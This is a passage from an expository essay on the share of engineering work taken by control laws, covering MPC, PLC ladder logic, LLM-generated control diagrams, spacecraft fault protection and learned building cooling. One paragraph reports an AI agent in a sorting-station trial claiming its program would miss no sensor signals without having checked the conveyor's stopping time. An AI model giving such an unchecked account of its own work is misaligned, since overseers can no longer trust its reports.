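    predicted y <= y_max
```

Here y is the measurement, and a larger weight w makes the controller move the actuator more gently. The program sends only the first command. It then takes a new measurement, corrects its prediction and solves the problem again, which lets it compensate for disturbances and model errors.

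An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to put limits inside the calculation. Steam heats a tank through a valve, and the tank's temperature is measured in degrees above its surroundings. On each pass, the new temperature is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.1 times the valve's percentage opening. The tank starts at 20 degrees with the valve 40% open. The new setpoint is 30 degrees, and anything hotter would spoil the product. The valve can open at once, but it can close by only 20 percentage points per pass.

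One controller targets 30 degrees on every pass, then limits its command to what the valve can do. The other is a model predictive controller (MPC) that plans several passes ahead, with w set to zero.

| Pass | Trimmed command | Temperature | MPC command | Temperature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 26.0 | 100% | 26.0 |
| 2 | 92% | 30.0 | 85% | 29.3 |
| 3 | 72% | 31.2 | 66% | 30.0 |
| 4 | 52% | 30.2 | 60% | 30.0 |

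The first controller reaches the setpoint sooner, but it then needs the valve 60% open and can only get it down to 72%. It spoils the product on the third pass. The MPC predicts that the valve will close too slowly, so it starts closing the valve earlier. Checking the first controller's commands against the valve's limits after they are calculated would not help, because each command already respects those limits.

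Model predictive control (MPC) brings constraint handling into the control law, but most of the other supporting work remains. According to Desborough and Miller, an MPC usually sends its commands as setpoints to existing PID loops, so it does not fix a sticking valve in one of those loops. ABB says that advanced controllers rely heavily on the basic loops performing well. Plants also seldom use MPC during startup and shutdown, so they need other procedures for those periods.

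Operators can make an MPC ineffective without switching it off. Desborough and Miller report that as many as 30% of MPC controllers were out of service, and that operators had undermined a similar number by setting the limits too tightly. If an operator restricted the steam valve in the example to between 38% and 42%, the program would keep the valve in that range and the tank would never get near 30 degrees. The constraint handling would be working correctly, and the fault would be in the limits or in the operator's reasons for distrusting the controller.

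Plants accepted this extra work because of the possible gains. A major vendor put the improvement from advanced control at 3–5% in throughput and 10–20% in quality variability, according to an IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) overview of the process industries.

#### Where the effort in an MPC project goes

An MPC project begins with plant tests. Engineers move one input, wait for the plant to settle and record the response. For a unit with 10 inputs, eight steps per input and four hours per step, the tests last 320 hours, or about 13 days of disturbed production.

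Modelling turns the recorded responses into equations. A process with 10 inputs and 20 measurements has 200 possible input-measurement pairs, though many inputs have no effect on a given measurement. Across hundreds of Honeywell projects, engineering typically cost $250 to $1,000 per pair. This covers designing and running the tests and fitting and checking the model, but not software, hardware, training or lost production. If half of the 200 pairs mattered, the engineering would cost between $25,000 and $100,000.

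During commissioning, engineers connect the MPC to the PID loops, compare its predictions with the plant's behavior, adjust the weights and train the operators. Desborough and Miller give no cost for this stage, but they say engineers commission controllers very rarely and spend most of their time monitoring and maintaining existing ones.

A hydrocracker at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland shows what maintenance could involve. In 1994 the refinery installed a model predictive controller on this unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. It upgraded the controller in 1998 without new plant tests. That year the feed and the desired products changed, and the reactor temperatures began to oscillate. The controller was often stuck at its limits, so the program that maximized the feed could not run safely.

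The refinery did not want to repeat the full tests because of the cost, delay and load on its staff, so a consultant ran a restricted test and updated a small fraction of the models. A review also found that four key PID loops were poorly tuned. After engineers retuned them and changed several temperature limits, the feed maximizer ran again and throughput rose. Updating the models was only part of the repair. This is consistent with earlier interviews in which Honeywell's customers said that MPC problems usually came from how people operated the plant, not from inaccurate models.

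Control engineers often say that modelling takes most of the effort in an MPC project. This is plausible, but the claim seems to rest on experience rather than published records of hours. Honeywell's cost per model is not enough to confirm it without the total project cost. A hundred models at $600 each cost $60,000, which is half of a $120,000 project but a fifth of a $300,000 one. Modelling's share also depends on whether plant tests count as modelling and how many years of maintenance the total includes.

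If the claim is true, MPC is an exception to the pattern of the control law taking a small share of the hours. The model is part of the control law even under the narrow definition, so the hours spent building it count toward that share. More than half the hours in an MPC project could then go to the control law, compared with a few percent for the PID loops beneath it.

### Machine logic at Lamb Technicon

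Factories that make separate parts use a different kind of control. A machining line has to clamp a part, drill it, release it and move it on, so most of its logic consists of conditions that are true or false. In the United States, engineers usually write this logic as ladder diagrams, which imitate the relay circuits that factories used before computers. Each line of a diagram, or rung, switches one output. A simple rung might say:

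```
Operate = (PartArrives OR Operate) AND NOT Done AND NOT Alarm
```

The machine starts when a part arrives, keeps running because Operate is now true, and stops when it finishes or an alarm comes on.

In *The Practice of Industrial Logic Design*, Lucas and Tilbury studied how engineers wrote such programs at Lamb Technicon, which built large machining systems. From September to December 2001, they observed designers for about 110 hours on 28 days, across three projects at different stages. They mostly noted what each designer was doing in ten-minute intervals and later sorted the intervals into categories. The programs had tens of thousands of rungs, and a typical project took four to six people about six months.

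A machine in automatic mode repeats its production cycle without an operator's help. The logic for this mode is the nearest equivalent to a control law, and Lucas and Tilbury write that it is "generally reported to be about 10% of the total." This figure is an estimate from practitioners rather than a count of rungs, and the researchers do not say how many people gave it or how much their answers varied.

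A count would have been difficult anyway, because Lamb's designers generally wrote one rung per output. The rung that advances a drill could contain the conditions for automatic and manual operation as well as several safety conditions, so anyone counting would have had to decide which part of the rung belonged to which function.

The other 90% included:

- interlocks to keep the machine from injuring people or damaging itself
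- manual and semi-automatic modes, which had to obey the same interlocks
- special modes, such as one for diagnosing a spindle
- data for the operator's display and for diagnostic messages

Lucas and Tilbury do not divide the 90% among these functions, but they list the situations that designers tried to cover. A sensor or relay could fail, a tool could break, or the power could go out at any point in the cycle. Someone could bypass a safety device or alter the computer's memory by hand. If a technician replaced a failed processor, the new one had to correctly handle the half-finished parts still in the machine. Each of these could affect many rungs, whereas the production cycle was the same every time.

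The study's time measurements are separate from the 10% estimate and cover only the team leaders:

| Activity | Minutes | Share of project time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coordinating the project | 920 | 44% |
| Copying and modifying existing logic | 450 | 22% |
| Managing memory | 310 | 15% |
| Debugging | 200 | 10% |
| Devising new logic | 130 | 6% |
| Maintaining files | 70 | 3% |

These figures total about 35 hours, excluding planned meetings. Much of the coordination consisted of making sure the main controller and the separate computers on the cutting machines used the same signals in the same way. Memory management meant assigning addresses by hand, a task that reflects the tools of the time.

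The 6% for new logic does not measure the share spent on control laws, because new logic could be an interlock or a diagnostic message as easily as part of the production cycle, and much of the production cycle was probably copied from an earlier machine. Leaders also spend more time coordinating than the people they lead. The main project was in the middle of its development, and debugging would take a larger share in the later months, when the team installed the program on the machine, took it apart for shipping and retested it after reassembly.

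Other companies also reused old programs heavily, as Lamb did. Hajarnavis and Young (2008), in *An investigation into programmable logic controller software design techniques*, interviewed the people who planned control systems for car-body plants in Germany, Britain and the United States. Every organization had its own standard for making its programs alike, and many used similar software structures. Such standards let a team reuse interlocks and operator modes, so those functions could fill most of a program without taking most of the working hours.

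### Spec2Control and the work it leaves

In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues at ABB (2025) tested whether language models could take over some of this programming. They write that a mid-sized plant may need more than a year of work from a team of ten control engineers. The engineers start from a control narrative, a prose description of how the plant should run. It might require, for example, that acid flow into a reactor only while the tank is between 20% and 90% full. An engineer turns this into a diagram by choosing ready-made blocks from a library, connecting them and entering the alarm limits.

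Spec2Control breaks the narrative into sections and has a language model identify the control strategy, choose the blocks, connect them, and add interlocks and alarms. Ordinary software then lays out the diagram. The PID calculation is already inside a library block, so the model does not write it. Most of what Spec2Control automates is therefore supporting engineering, even though ABB calls the result control logic.

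The public test used ten narratives with 65 sections, covering plants such as a refinery, a steelworks and a paper mill. Real narratives are confidential, so the researchers had a language model write new ones from textbook passages and plant diagrams, and experienced engineers checked them. Experts also reviewed a reference diagram for each section. Running with GPT-5, Spec2Control produced these results:

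| Measure | Result |
|---|---:|
| Control strategy identified | 100% |
| Blocks for the strategy correct | 99.6% |
| Connections for the strategy correct | 98.6% |
| Alarm settings correct | 97.1% (168 of 173) |

The connection score covers only about three connections per diagram, while the diagram for the reactor has 32. Koziolek and colleagues left out "glue logic" (the timers, arithmetic and true-or-false conditions between the main blocks) because engineers can write it correctly in many ways. Interlocks depend on that logic, so the scores mainly reflect the parts that follow standard patterns and reflect little of the safety conditions that occupied Lamb's designers. The researchers also did not run the diagrams against a simulated plant.

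The claimed saving of 94–96% of human labor is an estimate, because nobody timed engineers doing the work. The researchers allowed a set time for checking each element of a diagram, which gave a median review time of 42.8 minutes per section. They assumed that drawing the diagram by hand takes two to three times as long, or 86 to 128 minutes, and that correcting the generated version takes five minutes, which is 4–6% of the manual time.

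This calculation leaves out review, which both methods need. With 42.8 minutes of review added to each, the generated diagram takes about 48 minutes and the manual one takes 128 to 171, so the saving drops to between 63% and 72%. That would still be large, and the language model costs only about 63 cents per section, but review would account for nine tenths of the labor on a generated diagram.

Engineers also have to resolve gaps in the narrative, add logic that appears only in plant drawings, simulate the result and take it through acceptance tests. Spec2Control did not yet produce operator displays or startup and shutdown sequences. In trials on commercial projects, the team had to interview experienced engineers about each block library and write a separate set of prompts for it.

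Programming is also only one stage of a project. In *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the usual work into selecting the controller, installing and wiring it, programming it and testing it in simulation, and commissioning it on site.

AI agents have since begun to do some of the later work. In *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues had agents write and install the control program for a real sorting station with a conveyor, a robot arm and, in a second trial, a camera. The agents produced a working system and revised it when the task changed, but they needed help during commissioning. When messages from the sensor and conveyor interface failed an error check, an agent suspected the communication settings. Its own program was reading only five bytes of a six-byte reply, which the agent discovered only after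 an outside request to inspect the raw data.

In the second trial, an agent reported that the program would miss no sensor signals while analyzing an image, because it would already have sent the conveyor a stop command. The code did send that command first, but the program could still miss a signal if the conveyor stopped too slowly, and the agent had not checked its stopping time.

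## Spacecraft fault protection and the case for building it into the controller

When a sensor fails in a factory, somebody can stop the line and inspect the sensor. A radio signal from a spacecraft at Saturn takes over an hour to reach Earth, and the engineers' reply takes just as long to arrive. The engineers may not even be listening when a fault occurs, since NASA (2009) reports in its *Study on Flight Software Complexity* that days or even weeks can pass between contacts with a deep-space craft.

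Some events also allow only one attempt. In *Results from the NASA Spacecraft Fault Management Workshop*, Newhouse, McDougal and colleagues give the example of a flyby, in which the spacecraft has between a few hours and a few weeks to collect all its data. A craft that fails to fire its engine on time may fly past the planet instead of entering orbit. Fault protection is the set of onboard functions that detect and handle such problems. Satellites near Earth need less of it because they can usually shut down most equipment and wait for operators, who often respond within a day.

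### One fault, from symptom to safe mode

Suppose a spacecraft uses small thrusters to keep its antenna pointed at Earth, and one of them stops working. The control law, often a form of PID, fires thrusters to correct any pointing error. Without the failed thruster, the craft drifts and the error grows.

A monitor checks the error once a second and reports a fault when the error exceeds 0.5 degrees in ten consecutive checks. Engineers call this requirement persistence, and it prevents brief noise from triggering a response.

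The software then has to isolate the fault, because a bad gyroscope or star tracker (a camera used to determine orientation from the stars) could also produce a large pointing error. If the two sensors' readings conflict, one of the sensors is probably wrong. If both show that the craft's rotation did not change when the thruster fired, the thruster is more likely to be at fault. A table that assigns one cause to each symptom cannot distinguish between these cases.

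The software responds by switching to a backup set of thrusters. Many thrusters need a warm catalyst, so the software has to turn on the backup set's heaters and wait before firing. The pointing error persists in the meantime, and software that reacts to it again too soon may switch away from a backup that would have worked.

If the backup fails too, the craft enters safe mode. It cancels its planned activities, turns off nonessential equipment, keeps its solar panels facing the Sun and waits for instructions. During an engine burn to enter orbit, safe mode could end the mission. Some teams therefore build software that repairs the fault and resumes the burn. Others have the craft ignore such faults during the burn, reasoning that healthy equipment is unlikely to fail in so short a time.

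Responses can also interfere with one another. A low battery might trigger a response that turns the heaters off while the thruster response is turning them on. Kevin Barltrop, who led the study's work on fault protection at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), calls managing these interactions the biggest problem in the industry. Running one response at a time makes the craft more predictable, but an urgent response may then have to wait for a minor one.

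### Software growth and the 2009 study

NASA's Office of the Chief Engineer commissioned the study in 2007, after several missions had software problems before or after launch. Engineers from five institutions took part, and the report appeared in March 2009. It includes line counts for missions going back to the 1960s:

| Robotic mission | Year in NASA's chart | Lines of flight software |
|---|---:|---:|
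| Mariner 6 | 1969 | 30 |
| Viking | 1975 | 5,000 |
| Voyager | 1977 | 3,000 |
| Galileo | 1989 | 8,000 |
| Mars Pathfinder | 1997 | 175,000 |
| Deep Space 1 | 1999 | 349,000 |
| Mars Exploration Rovers | 2004 | 555,000 |
| Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter | 2005 | 545,000 |

NASA summarized the trend as tenfold growth about every ten years. That rate depends heavily on Mariner 6, which had only 30 lines of code. Software grew tenfold about every eight and a half years from Mariner 6 to the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, but from Viking to the same orbiter, tenfold growth took nearly 15 years. Three other institutions in the study, Goddard, Marshall and the Applied Physics Laboratory, showed no growth trend. Goddard's engineers had expected this because many of their science missions were similar. NASA attributed most of the growth elsewhere to more ambitious missions.

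The counts cover whole programs, so they do not show what share of the code is control law. NASA called fault protection a "sizable portion" of flight software without giving a percentage.

Its case study of LISA, a planned group of three spacecraft for detecting gravitational waves, shows how supporting work can grow even when the type of control law is familiar. Engineers expected to use PID again, but with at least twice the usual number of sensors and actuators, twice as many control modes, and fault checks on at least twice as many measurements. The control laws still required new designs because each craft had to follow free-floating masses inside it to within about a nanometer.

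NASA gave fault protection special attention because it had caused trouble late in several projects. It depends on nearly every other part of the spacecraft, so engineers cannot test it fully until those parts work, and by then launch is close.

### Cost, late changes and testing

NASA's program office for mid-sized planetary missions had already examined five projects and found that the cost of fault protection and autonomy grew significantly in four of them. According to Newhouse and colleagues, the office chose the five partly because they had exceeded their budgets, so four out of five is a poor estimate of how often this happens. The finding still suggests that fault protection was a common reason for overruns.

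To find out why, NASA held a workshop in New Orleans in April 2008 for about 100 specialists from government, industry and universities. The participants agreed that they had underestimated fault protection from the start of their projects. Many mission teams had won approval by accepting a fairly high risk to save money, then became more cautious as launch approached and added protection that they had not planned for in the design.

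On one mission, some of the extra work came from settling a misunderstanding about the term "single fault tolerant." The contractor thought it meant the craft could survive either a broken part or an operator's mistake, while the project team thought the craft had to survive both at once.

Reusing old software also caused problems. One mission inherited a fault-protection design with little redundancy, and adding redundancy made the system much harder to understand and test. Another inherited a design more complex than it needed and had to test and operate the parts it didn't need.

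Cost growth peaked during integration and testing. A planetary mission that misses its launch window can wait years for another, so managers tended to add people rather than delay. Staffing records from one mission show the team growing beyond its planned size late in the project.

Adding staff did not always let teams finish testing. One workshop participant described a "fault protection death spiral," in which engineers kept finding and fixing problems but the rate of discovery never fell. Engineers told Barltrop that the test scripts were often at least as hard to debug as the flight software. Teams with Earth-orbiting craft, which could enter safe mode and wait for help, said this was not a common problem.

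The workshop also found that projects had no good way to measure progress on fault protection as a whole, because the work was spread across hardware, software, databases and ground procedures. This makes it hard to calculate fault protection's share of hours or cost even for a single mission. Counting only the fault-protection team's hours would miss the fault-protection work other teams did on their own equipment.

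The participants concluded that technology was not the limiting factor and that projects needed to handle fault protection with more attention and discipline. Robert Rasmussen, a JPL engineer who had been responsible for the attitude control system of the Saturn orbiter Cassini, thought that starting earlier and tightening procedures would not be enough. In a 2008 paper that NASA included in the study, he argued that the usual design was part of the problem.

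### Treating faults as ordinary control

In that design, two systems control the spacecraft. A sequencer carries out planned commands, mostly at scheduled times, while fault protection monitors for faults and takes control when it detects one. Engineers have to make sure that each system gets control at the right time and that neither undoes the other's actions.

The handover can fail even when both systems follow their instructions. Suppose a sequence opens a valve to pressurize the fuel system, waits a fixed time for the pressure to settle, and moves on to the next step. If an unrelated fault interrupts the sequence, its timing no longer applies, so resuming may be unsafe. Restarting may not work either, because the pressure has already changed. The sequence specifies how long to wait but not what pressure the wait should produce.

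Rasmussen proposed basing every control decision on a goal, an estimate of the spacecraft's current state and a model of how the spacecraft behaves. The estimate includes its uncertainty, and it covers faults such as a dead thruster as well as the craft's orientation and speed.

For example, suppose the software starts with a 1% probability that a thruster is dead. It commands a firing, and the gyroscope shows no change in rotation. A dead thruster would give that result 98% of the time, and a healthy one 2% of the time because of noise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives:

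```
P(dead) = 0.01 * 0.98 / (0.01 * 0.98 + 0.99 * 0.02) = 0.33
```

If the noise in each reading is independent, a second firing with no effect raises the probability to 96%, and a third raises it to 99.9%. The monitor's rule of ten bad readings does not estimate this probability. Rasmussen also complains that engineers adjust these rules for unrelated reasons, such as avoiding false alarms or delaying one response until another has finished.

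When a thruster fails, the controller's response depends on the goal. If the antenna must stay pointed within 0.5 degrees of Earth, the controller can use the remaining thrusters differently or turn on the backup set. If the craft is coasting and 5 degrees is close enough, the controller may not need to do anything. Some attitude controllers already work around failed thrusters when they choose which ones to fire.

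A well-chosen goal can also make recovery easier. Engineers typically specify the burn that puts a craft into orbit as a change in velocity, which is correct only if the burn happens at the planned time. Rasmussen recommends specifying a change in energy, which depends much less on timing. A craft that lost several minutes to a fault could then resume the burn with a target that still made sense.

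A weakness of the thruster example is that engineers rarely know how likely a fault is, even roughly. Starting from a fault probability of 0.01% instead of 1% would delay the diagnosis by only about one firing. A fault missing from the model would be a bigger problem, because the software could assign the evidence to the wrong cause, and Rasmussen warns that most faults are either unanticipated or happen in surprising ways. Rasmussen therefore wants the model to allow for unknown behavior and engineers to choose responses partly by how much harm a wrong guess would do. Letting fuel into a backup set of thrusters, for instance, cannot be undone.

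If this argument is right, a large separate fault-handling layer is partly a design choice, much as separate limit checks are in a system that could use model predictive control. A single controller would need no handover between two systems and fewer duplicate checks. The total work might not fall much, since engineers would still have to study and model how each part fails and test the recovery. Rasmussen did not expect the scope of the task to shrink substantially.

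The control law's share might not rise much either, because only the choice of response would move into it. Diagnosis would belong to the state estimator, which the narrow definition of the control law excludes.

Rasmussen was the original architect of JPL's Mission Data System, which uses goals and states in this way, so he had an interest in the outcome. In the paper, he argues from principles and experience and does not compare the cost of building one spacecraft both ways.

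### Errors in the controller itself

The main reason to keep some protection separate is that the controller may be wrong. If its model of a thruster contains a mistake, the same error may affect both its commands and its diagnosis, and it may not detect the problem.

NASA roughly estimates that a good team leaves about one defect per thousand lines of code after testing, or 1,000 in a program of a million lines. If defects become ten times rarer with each step in severity, about 900 would be harmless, 90 moderately serious and nine potentially fatal. An exceptionally good process might leave a tenth as many defects.

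Comparing duplicate computers, as aircraft do, catches broken hardware but not a mistake that every copy shares. Having separate teams write different versions of the software helps less than one might expect. In experiments in the 1980s, Knight and Leveson found that different teams working from the same requirements tended to make the same kinds of errors.

JPL's Laboratory for Reliable Software suggested giving each critical part of the program a much simpler backup. The backup would take over if a check found the main version malfunctioning, and would do only enough to keep the spacecraft operating. If the main version fails with probability p and the backup with probability q, both fail with probability p × q, which is 1 in 100,000 when p is 1% and q is 0.1%.

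That formula assumes the failures are independent, but the laboratory wanted the same developer to write both versions. Suppose one in ten of the main version's failures came from a mistaken requirement that also made the backup fail. Both would then fail together at least once in 1,000 times, 100 times as often as the formula predicts.

Rasmussen also wanted a small supervisory layer outside the main controller to check whether the software was running and to switch from a failed computer to a spare, so the dispute is over how much else belongs in that layer.

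Deep Impact, which sent a probe into a comet in 2005, offers some support both for building fault protection into the controller and for keeping it separate. Its separate fault-protection system was built on the third generation of a JPL framework and ran system-level responses one at a time. According to Barltrop, conflicts between responses were not a memorable problem by the end of testing. This suggests a mature separate system can avoid much of the trouble Rasmussen attributed to separation.

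Deep Impact's design could leave the thrusters and their catalyst heaters temporarily in mismatched states. The engineers had recognized that a fault response should restore a whole function, such as the ability to thrust, and not just replace a broken part, but the design did not enforce this. A controller with working thrust as an explicit goal would have had reason to check the heaters, though a better-written fault response outside the controller could also have checked them.

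The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 shows a limit of both approaches. Ground software supplied thruster data in the wrong units, so navigators miscalculated the craft's path and it came too close to Mars. An integrated controller would not have detected the error, and neither would a separate monitor that relied on the same data. To catch it, a monitor would have needed independent information about the path as well as independent code.

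Rasmussen suggests one way for a controller to allow for errors in its own information. Some interplanetary craft adjust their Sun sensors according to their calculated distance from the Sun. If such a craft cannot find the Sun even with its backup sensors, it should eventually discard the calculated distance and try other settings. This makes the controller less dependent on one piece of data, but only if a designer has thought to include the fallback.

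### What NASA did with the proposal

The summary of the 2009 study called the separation of fault protection from normal control a mistake that NASA should correct, but none of the study's 16 formal recommendations was to merge the two. The four recommendations on fault protection were for standard terminology in a handbook, closer review of mission proposals, university courses, and research on containing software faults.

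NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft not yet approved by the agency, tells engineers to design normal and abnormal behavior together. It also describes fault management as a subsystem and an engineering discipline, with its own requirements, tests and reviews. The draft follows Rasmussen's advice to consider faults from the start, but does not require a single controller. A presentation on the project, *The Development of NASA's Fault Management Handbook*, criticizes teams for often ignoring faults until the normal design was fairly stable and then patching it. It lists new architectures, including model-based ones, as a possible solution.

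Fesq writes in *Reflections on NASA's 2012 Fault Management Workshop* that several missions in recent years had run over budget and fallen behind schedule while testing their fault detection and responses.

NASA had already flown software close to what Rasmussen described. In 1999 the Remote Agent experiment on Deep Space 1 used models of the spacecraft's components to work out the most probable faults and plan a recovery. A successor to Livingstone, its diagnosis program, flew on Earth Observer 1. *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, written by engineers involved in both flights, reports that no spacecraft project then used the technology in operations. NASA thought the most likely reason was that managers saw the approach as risky and few engineers were trained in it. The engineers weighed its drawbacks against its benefits and, as their title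 indicates, considered some of the obstacles intrinsic.

*Fault Management Architectures and the Challenges of Providing Software Assurance* (Savarino, Fitz and colleagues, 2015) found that fault protection still had no standard design and that its implementation varied from mission to mission. NASA's more recent *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) gives more attention to errors in the software itself. It advises teams building critical systems to prevent software faults before launch and to detect and limit the effects of any that appear in flight. A unified controller could do some of this by comparing its predictions with the spacecraft's actual behavior, but it would still need an outside check in case the software making the comparison was at fault.

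## Machine learning in production and in plant control, 2015 to 2025

Engineers wrote most of the control laws described so far by hand. In machine learning, a program instead derives its rule from data, such as records of which advertisements people clicked. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that teams could build and launch such programs fairly quickly and cheaply, but that maintaining them was difficult and expensive. "Technical debt" is the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 term for the extra work that building software quickly creates later.

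### What the 5% and 95% figures claim

Sculley and colleagues wrote that a mature system might be at most 5% learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data into and out of a general-purpose learning package. A shop that wants to predict its sales can download a learning package, but it has to write code to merge its sales records, fill in missing days, convert the data to the package's format and turn the predictions into orders.

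The percentages refer to code, not hours or cost. The paper gives no line count, sample of systems or method for them, and its use of "might" marks them as an illustration of how far glue code can grow. They also apply only to systems built around a general-purpose package. Sculley and colleagues used them to argue that a team could save money by writing its own learning code, so they thought at least some of the glue was avoidable. Later commentary has sometimes repeated the 95% as a fact about all machine-learning code.

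The paper also claims more broadly, without giving a number, that only a tiny fraction of the code in many machine-learning systems does any learning or prediction. Checking this requires deciding whether to count the package's code. If the shop writes 1,000 lines and 50 of them deal with learning, the learning share is 5%, but counting another 100,000 lines from the package raises it to 99%. Whether to count settings files also matters, since in a mature system they can have far more lines than the program.

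### Data dependencies and feedback loops

Much of the maintenance that Sculley and colleagues describe would not show up in a line count. A model depends on its data much as a program depends on other programs, but engineers have fewer tools for tracing which models use which data. In one of their examples, a model learns to compensate for a calibration error in an input, so its predictions can go wrong when another team quietly corrects the error. In another, a company changes its product numbers but keeps the old ones. A year later, someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, which the model still relies on for some products.

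A feedback loop arises when a model affects the data it will later learn from. A program that learns from clicks gets no clicks on products it never shows, so it cannot learn whether people would have liked them. Showing some products at random reduces this problem. Loops can also connect two systems that share no code. If one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, improving either one changes what people click and therefore what the other learns.

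### Learned control of building cooling

Both problems came up when Google and DeepMind, its sister company, used machine learning to run cooling equipment. A large building's chiller plant cools water with machines called chillers, pumps it around the building and usually releases the heat outdoors through cooling towers. Hand-written rules determine which machines run and at what setpoints, and feedback loops in the equipment hold those setpoints. The best combination of machines and setpoints changes with the weather and the number of people inside, so good rules are hard to write.

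Google started with cooling in its own data centers. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that a 2016 system only recommended settings, which operators found too much work to carry out. Its successor applied the settings directly. Energy savings averaged around 30% compared with past performance, even though engineers had limited the system to a narrow range of settings for safety.

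Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method for a university campus and for a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. Their partner was Trane, which supplies building management systems. The controller, BCOOLER, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. Here, using less energy brings more reward. Each pass works roughly like this:

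```
every 5 minutes:
    list up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey the fixed limits
    for each one, predict energy use and 24 limited measurements
    discard it if any prediction, plus a margin for uncertainty, breaks a limit
    usually choose the lowest predicted energy use, plus a margin
    5% of the time, try a promising but less certain combination
```

The predictions come from ten neural networks, which are large formulas that a computer fits to data. The ten have the same structure but start from different random values, so the spread of their predictions indicates how uncertain a prediction is. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F, and the networks predict a peak of 44.6°F on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5°F. BCOOLER adds the standard deviation to the average, gets 45.1°F and rejects the settings, even though the average is within the limit.

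Each network makes 25 predictions, 24 of them about limits. BCOOLER therefore handles constraints inside the control law, as model predictive control does, but people still have to supply the limits.

### Data, tests and limits

The team chose 50 of 176 available measurements. Its records had gaps, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, readings stuck at one value, and readings in different units from the limits. A checklist from the first site made this work much quicker at the second.

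BCOOLER adjusted to some calibration errors by itself. One chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main thermometer, which was used to check the water against the 45°F limit. BCOOLER learned to set that chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements BCOOLER found, but it is also the kind of dependency that Sculley and colleagues warned about. If a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setpoint would put the water 2°F over the limit until the networks adapted. The team retrained the networks every day, which shortens that period.

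The old rules had rarely changed some settings, so the historical records contained little information about their effects. Networks trained on these records often predicted energy use well from the weather and the building's cooling load while ignoring the settings. Such a network is useless for control because it predicts the same energy use whatever the settings are. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal this fault.

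The engineers worked out a few dozen relationships from expert knowledge and plant data. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kilowatts of cooling) but less at 800 tons. They then varied one setting at a time and checked whether the network's prediction changed by about the right amount. The average score on these tests became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new version.

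Choosing better inputs fixed much of the problem. The team also stopped training on data from the old rules, although it had about ten times as much of it as data from BCOOLER. This created a feedback loop, because BCOOLER then learned only from the results of its own choices. Its occasional experiments provided some data on settings it would not otherwise have chosen.

Defining the limits took repeated work with Trane and the building managers. BCOOLER had to obey 59 limits on its settings and 24 on measurements such as water temperature. Managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation, but they had never needed to write every limit as an inequality. Some combinations of limits left BCOOLER with no permitted settings. In other cases, BCOOLER's limits prohibited actions taken under the old rules, which showed the team that those limits were too strict.

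Engineers also wrote part of the control law by hand. Chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The team therefore wrote rules for how many chillers to run and left the other settings to the learned part of the controller.

### Fallback and operator control

The old rules ran each plant by default, and the equipment did not act on BCOOLER's recommendations until an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the old rules automatically if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Trane and the DeepMind team could each turn BCOOLER off at any time, but only Trane could turn it back on after a manual shutdown. The building management system also checked each command and could change it.

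Under these arrangements, somebody had to keep the old controller working, so maintaining it is part of the work of running the learned one. Luo and colleagues did not measure whether operators trusted BCOOLER. At Google's data centers, operators had asked whether they could get the savings without carrying out each recommendation by hand. This suggests some trust, but they could also take back control at any time.

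### Results of the cooling trials

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and the old rules controlled the plant on alternate days, so both worked under similar weather and demand. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each change of controller, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that BCOOLER saved 9% of the chiller plant's energy at the campus and 13% at the mixed-use building, and describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

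Alternating days makes these savings more convincing than the 30% from the data centers, but the savings may not apply to a full year. The trials took place between warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high. But engineers had tuned the old rules before the trials, so BCOOLER might save more against a typical plant. The team also fixed software during the trials and had no time to test each change separately, so nobody knows how much of the savings came from better data, better limits or the learning method.

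Luo and colleagues write that data quality and limits took "significant time," but they report no hours, costs or line counts. The paper has 36 authors, nine of them from Trane, which suggests a large project but doesn't show how the work was divided. It also lists eight remedies for problems the team met, but counting them would not give the control law's share of the work, because one may have taken a week and another several months. The paper therefore cannot be used to check the 5% and 95% figures. Luo and colleagues do say that large-scale use would require much less engineering at each new site.

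### Later use in a gas plant and fusion research

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses learned controllers from Yokogawa, a maker of plant control systems, to remove acid gases from natural gas with an amine solvent. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that engineers tested the controllers' responses to disturbances and limits before the rollout, and that the plant kept its interlocks.

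In early results, amine and steam use fell by 10–15% and power use by about 5%. These figures are harder to judge than those for BCOOLER, because the reports omit the trial's length and the baseline for comparison, and the evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa has since made AI functions a standard part of its plant control system, and that version went on sale in November 2026, according to its press release on CENTUM R7.02 (2026).

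A tokamak is a fusion device that uses magnets to hold plasma, a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. If the plasma is tall and narrow, any vertical drift grows exponentially unless a controller corrects it. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 runs on that machine ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and that vertical drift caused 77% of these disruptions.

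Their controller reads the plasma's height and sets the voltage on a coil. Its reward on each step is the reduction in the height error:

```
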